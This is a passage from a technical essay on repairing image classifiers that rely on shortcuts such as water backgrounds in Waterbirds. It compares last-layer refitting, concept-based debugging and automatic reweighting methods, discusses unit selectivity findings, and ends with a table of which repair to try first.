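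These networks had first trained on ImageNet, which may have taught them a lot about birds. But the method also helped a small network trained from scratch on coloured digits. A new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6% when colour matched the class in 95% of training images, and from zero to 77.3% when it matched in all of them. A network trained without the colour shortcut reached 94.5%. The network had learned less about the shapes of the digits when the shortcut was stronger.

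Retraining only the last layer is also not enough when the earlier layers rely mostly on the wrong kind of evidence. When an image's shape and texture suggested different classes, a network trained on ImageNet chose the class that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those altered images gave 81.4%.

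### The cost of finding exceptions

To label the groups, someone has to know what the shortcut is and mark it in each image. This adds one label per image, compared with 112 concept labels, but the images that matter most are rare.

Suppose a team wants 100 photographs from each Waterbirds group and has only new images with the same proportions as the training set. About one waterbird in 20 is on land, so the team would have to look through about 2,000 waterbirds to find 100 on land, and about 2,000 landbirds to find 100 on water. Bontempelli and colleagues' reviewers took about six seconds to judge whether an image patch showed a bird or its background. At that speed, checking 4,000 photographs would take almost seven hours. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' volunteers edited a model in 34 seconds, though with smaller gains than fine-tuning.

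The search may be harder in practice than benchmarks suggest. Kirichenko and colleagues note that competing methods also rely on validation sets with many examples from rare groups, even if only to tune their settings. They argue that anyone with group labels should also use them to train the model. They refit the layer on images the network had not trained on, because reusing its training images worked significantly worse.

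A named unit could shorten the search for waterbirds without a water background. If the "water background" unit is reasonably accurate, a person can sort the waterbird images by its score and check the lowest ones first. The score is used only to find likely exceptions, and the person's labels correct its mistakes before they affect the repair.

Other researchers have tried to remove the need for group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a method by Qiu and others that refits the last layer on withheld training images, giving more weight to those with a high loss. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) also aims to avoid group labels.

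### Concept feedback against automatic methods

An appendix to *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* compares CBDebug, which turns a person's feedback on concepts into weights on images, with two methods that use no such feedback, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure. Learning from Failure trains one network to exaggerate the bias and gives more weight to the images that this network does poorly on. All three methods used PIP-Net, the part-prototype network. The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations.

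| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 52.4% ± 2.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% ± 2.6 | 51.9% ± 1.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 75.4% ± 0.8 | 56.0% ± 1.4 |
| CBDebug, reweighting only | 74.2% ± 4.8 | 56.1% ± 1.3 |
| CBDebug, full method | 79.4% ± 4.3 | 57.3% ± 3.1 |

The full CBDebug method had the highest averages, but its lead over Learning from Failure on MetaShift was small compared with the variation between sessions. When CBDebug only reweighted the images, it did no better than Learning from Failure. People's feedback seems to have helped mainly through augmentation, which neither automatic method could do because neither identifies which patches show the shortcut.

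Just Train Twice did much worse here than in Kirichenko and colleagues' table, where it reached 86.7% on Waterbirds. Both the network and the tuning were different. Enouen and Galhotra chose the settings by average validation accuracy to avoid using group labels. This is a fair test for a user who has no group labels, but it favours settings that let the network keep relying on a shortcut that helps average accuracy. The settings printed in the appendix match the options listed there only if the two numbers are in reverse order. If so, the chosen settings used the smallest extra weight for difficult images on both datasets and, on Waterbirds, the longest training for the first network. That long training may have left few mistakes to learn from.

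Enouen and Galhotra cite Kirichenko and colleagues' method of refitting the last layer but did not test it. On Waterbirds, CBDebug raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points, and refitting raised ResNet50's by 18. This suggests that group labels are worth having, but the networks differ and only refitting used those labels. A fairer test would refit PIP-Net's last layer on a balanced set that took as long to label as the concepts took to review. Enouen and Galhotra don't report how long their students spent reviewing concepts.

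Two other comparisons come closer to giving both sides the same resources. Steinmann and colleagues used the same corrected images for their memory of corrections and for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning usually did better. In 2026, Madsen and colleagues gave their paired language models equal computing power, but that test measures the overhead of building the concepts in, not whether the concepts reduce the resources needed for repairs.

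### Units that respond to one class

Another possible cost is that units people can understand make a network less accurate. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested a version of this idea by training networks to have more or fewer units that prefer a single class. They measured each unit's preference with a selectivity index:

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

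Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one. Leavitt and Morcos added the network's average index to the training loss, with a setting that could reward or penalise selectivity.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs, ResNet18 normally had an average selectivity index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Using a penalty on selectivity to reduce the index to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.60%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and below 0.10 it fell steadily. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and a strong reward reduced it to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, another network lost only about two points of accuracy when its selectivity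 fell by a factor of 20.

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading its selectivity for a class over several units, so Leavitt and Morcos also looked for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. These sums became less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. Post-hoc concept models usually read their concepts from late layers, so class information may remain easy to find there even when it isn't apparent in individual units.

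Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), a summary by the same researchers, adds that less selective networks were more robust to blur and noise but easier to fool with deliberately altered images. Leavitt and Morcos caution that all their results come from one family of image classifiers.

These experiments don't show that named concepts reduce accuracy, because a unit can have a clear named meaning without being selective for one class. Suppose half of 200 equally common bird species have black wings, and a unit detects black wings perfectly. Its average activation is 1 for any black-winged species and 99/199, or about 0.50, across the other 199 species, so its selectivity index is only about 0.34.

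A high index can also come from a shortcut. A perfect "water background" unit is active for 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds in the Waterbirds training set, so its index is (0.95 − 0.05)/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.90. The same unit still detects water in the balanced test set, but its index there is zero because each type of bird is on water half the time, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

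Koh and colleagues' network that predicted the concepts as a side output is a more direct test of whether learning named concepts reduces accuracy. It did better than the ordinary network, and the error rose only when the answer had to depend on the concept scores alone. Leavitt and Morcos's results are still a reason not to assume that a network needs a "waterbird" unit, since it may do just as well without one.

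### What to try first

When a person knows which shortcut a model uses and has enough exceptions to it, refitting the last layer is the better first choice because it doesn't depend on the names being right. Deleting concepts makes more sense when exceptions are missing or too hard to find, as with Marks and colleagues' classifier, where every nurse in the training data was a woman. Testing the result still requires a few exceptions. Named units are most useful when the fault is unknown, because a person can use them to find a possible cause and then test it.

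| Situation | What to try first | What it needs | What would show it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong case | Correct the concept score and rerun the label head; in a network without a bottleneck, have a person correct the answer | Someone who judges that concept more reliably than the unit does | The answer stays wrong with true concept values, or similar cases keep failing |
| A known shortcut | Refit the last layer on a balanced set; if there are too few exceptions, delete all the concepts that carry the shortcut | Held-out images with group labels, or named units that someone has checked | Worst-group accuracy on separate images doesn't rise, or related concepts replace the deleted ones |
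| New data | Label a small sample, find out whether the concept scores or the label head is wrong, and refit that part | Answers and concept labels for a few dozen new images, and more for the refit | On other new images, the model is still less accurate than an ordinary network fine-tuned on the same labels |
| A missing concept | Add the concept and refit the label head; if nobody can name what is missing, fine-tune an ordinary network | Examples or a text description of the concept, and labelled images to check the new unit | Many errors remain when the head receives true values for every concept |
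| An unknown fault | Collect the errors, look for concepts they share, and test whether changing those concepts fixes them | Labelled images from actual use, and someone who knows the subject | No concept explains the errors, or changing the suspected ones fixes no more errors than changing random ones |
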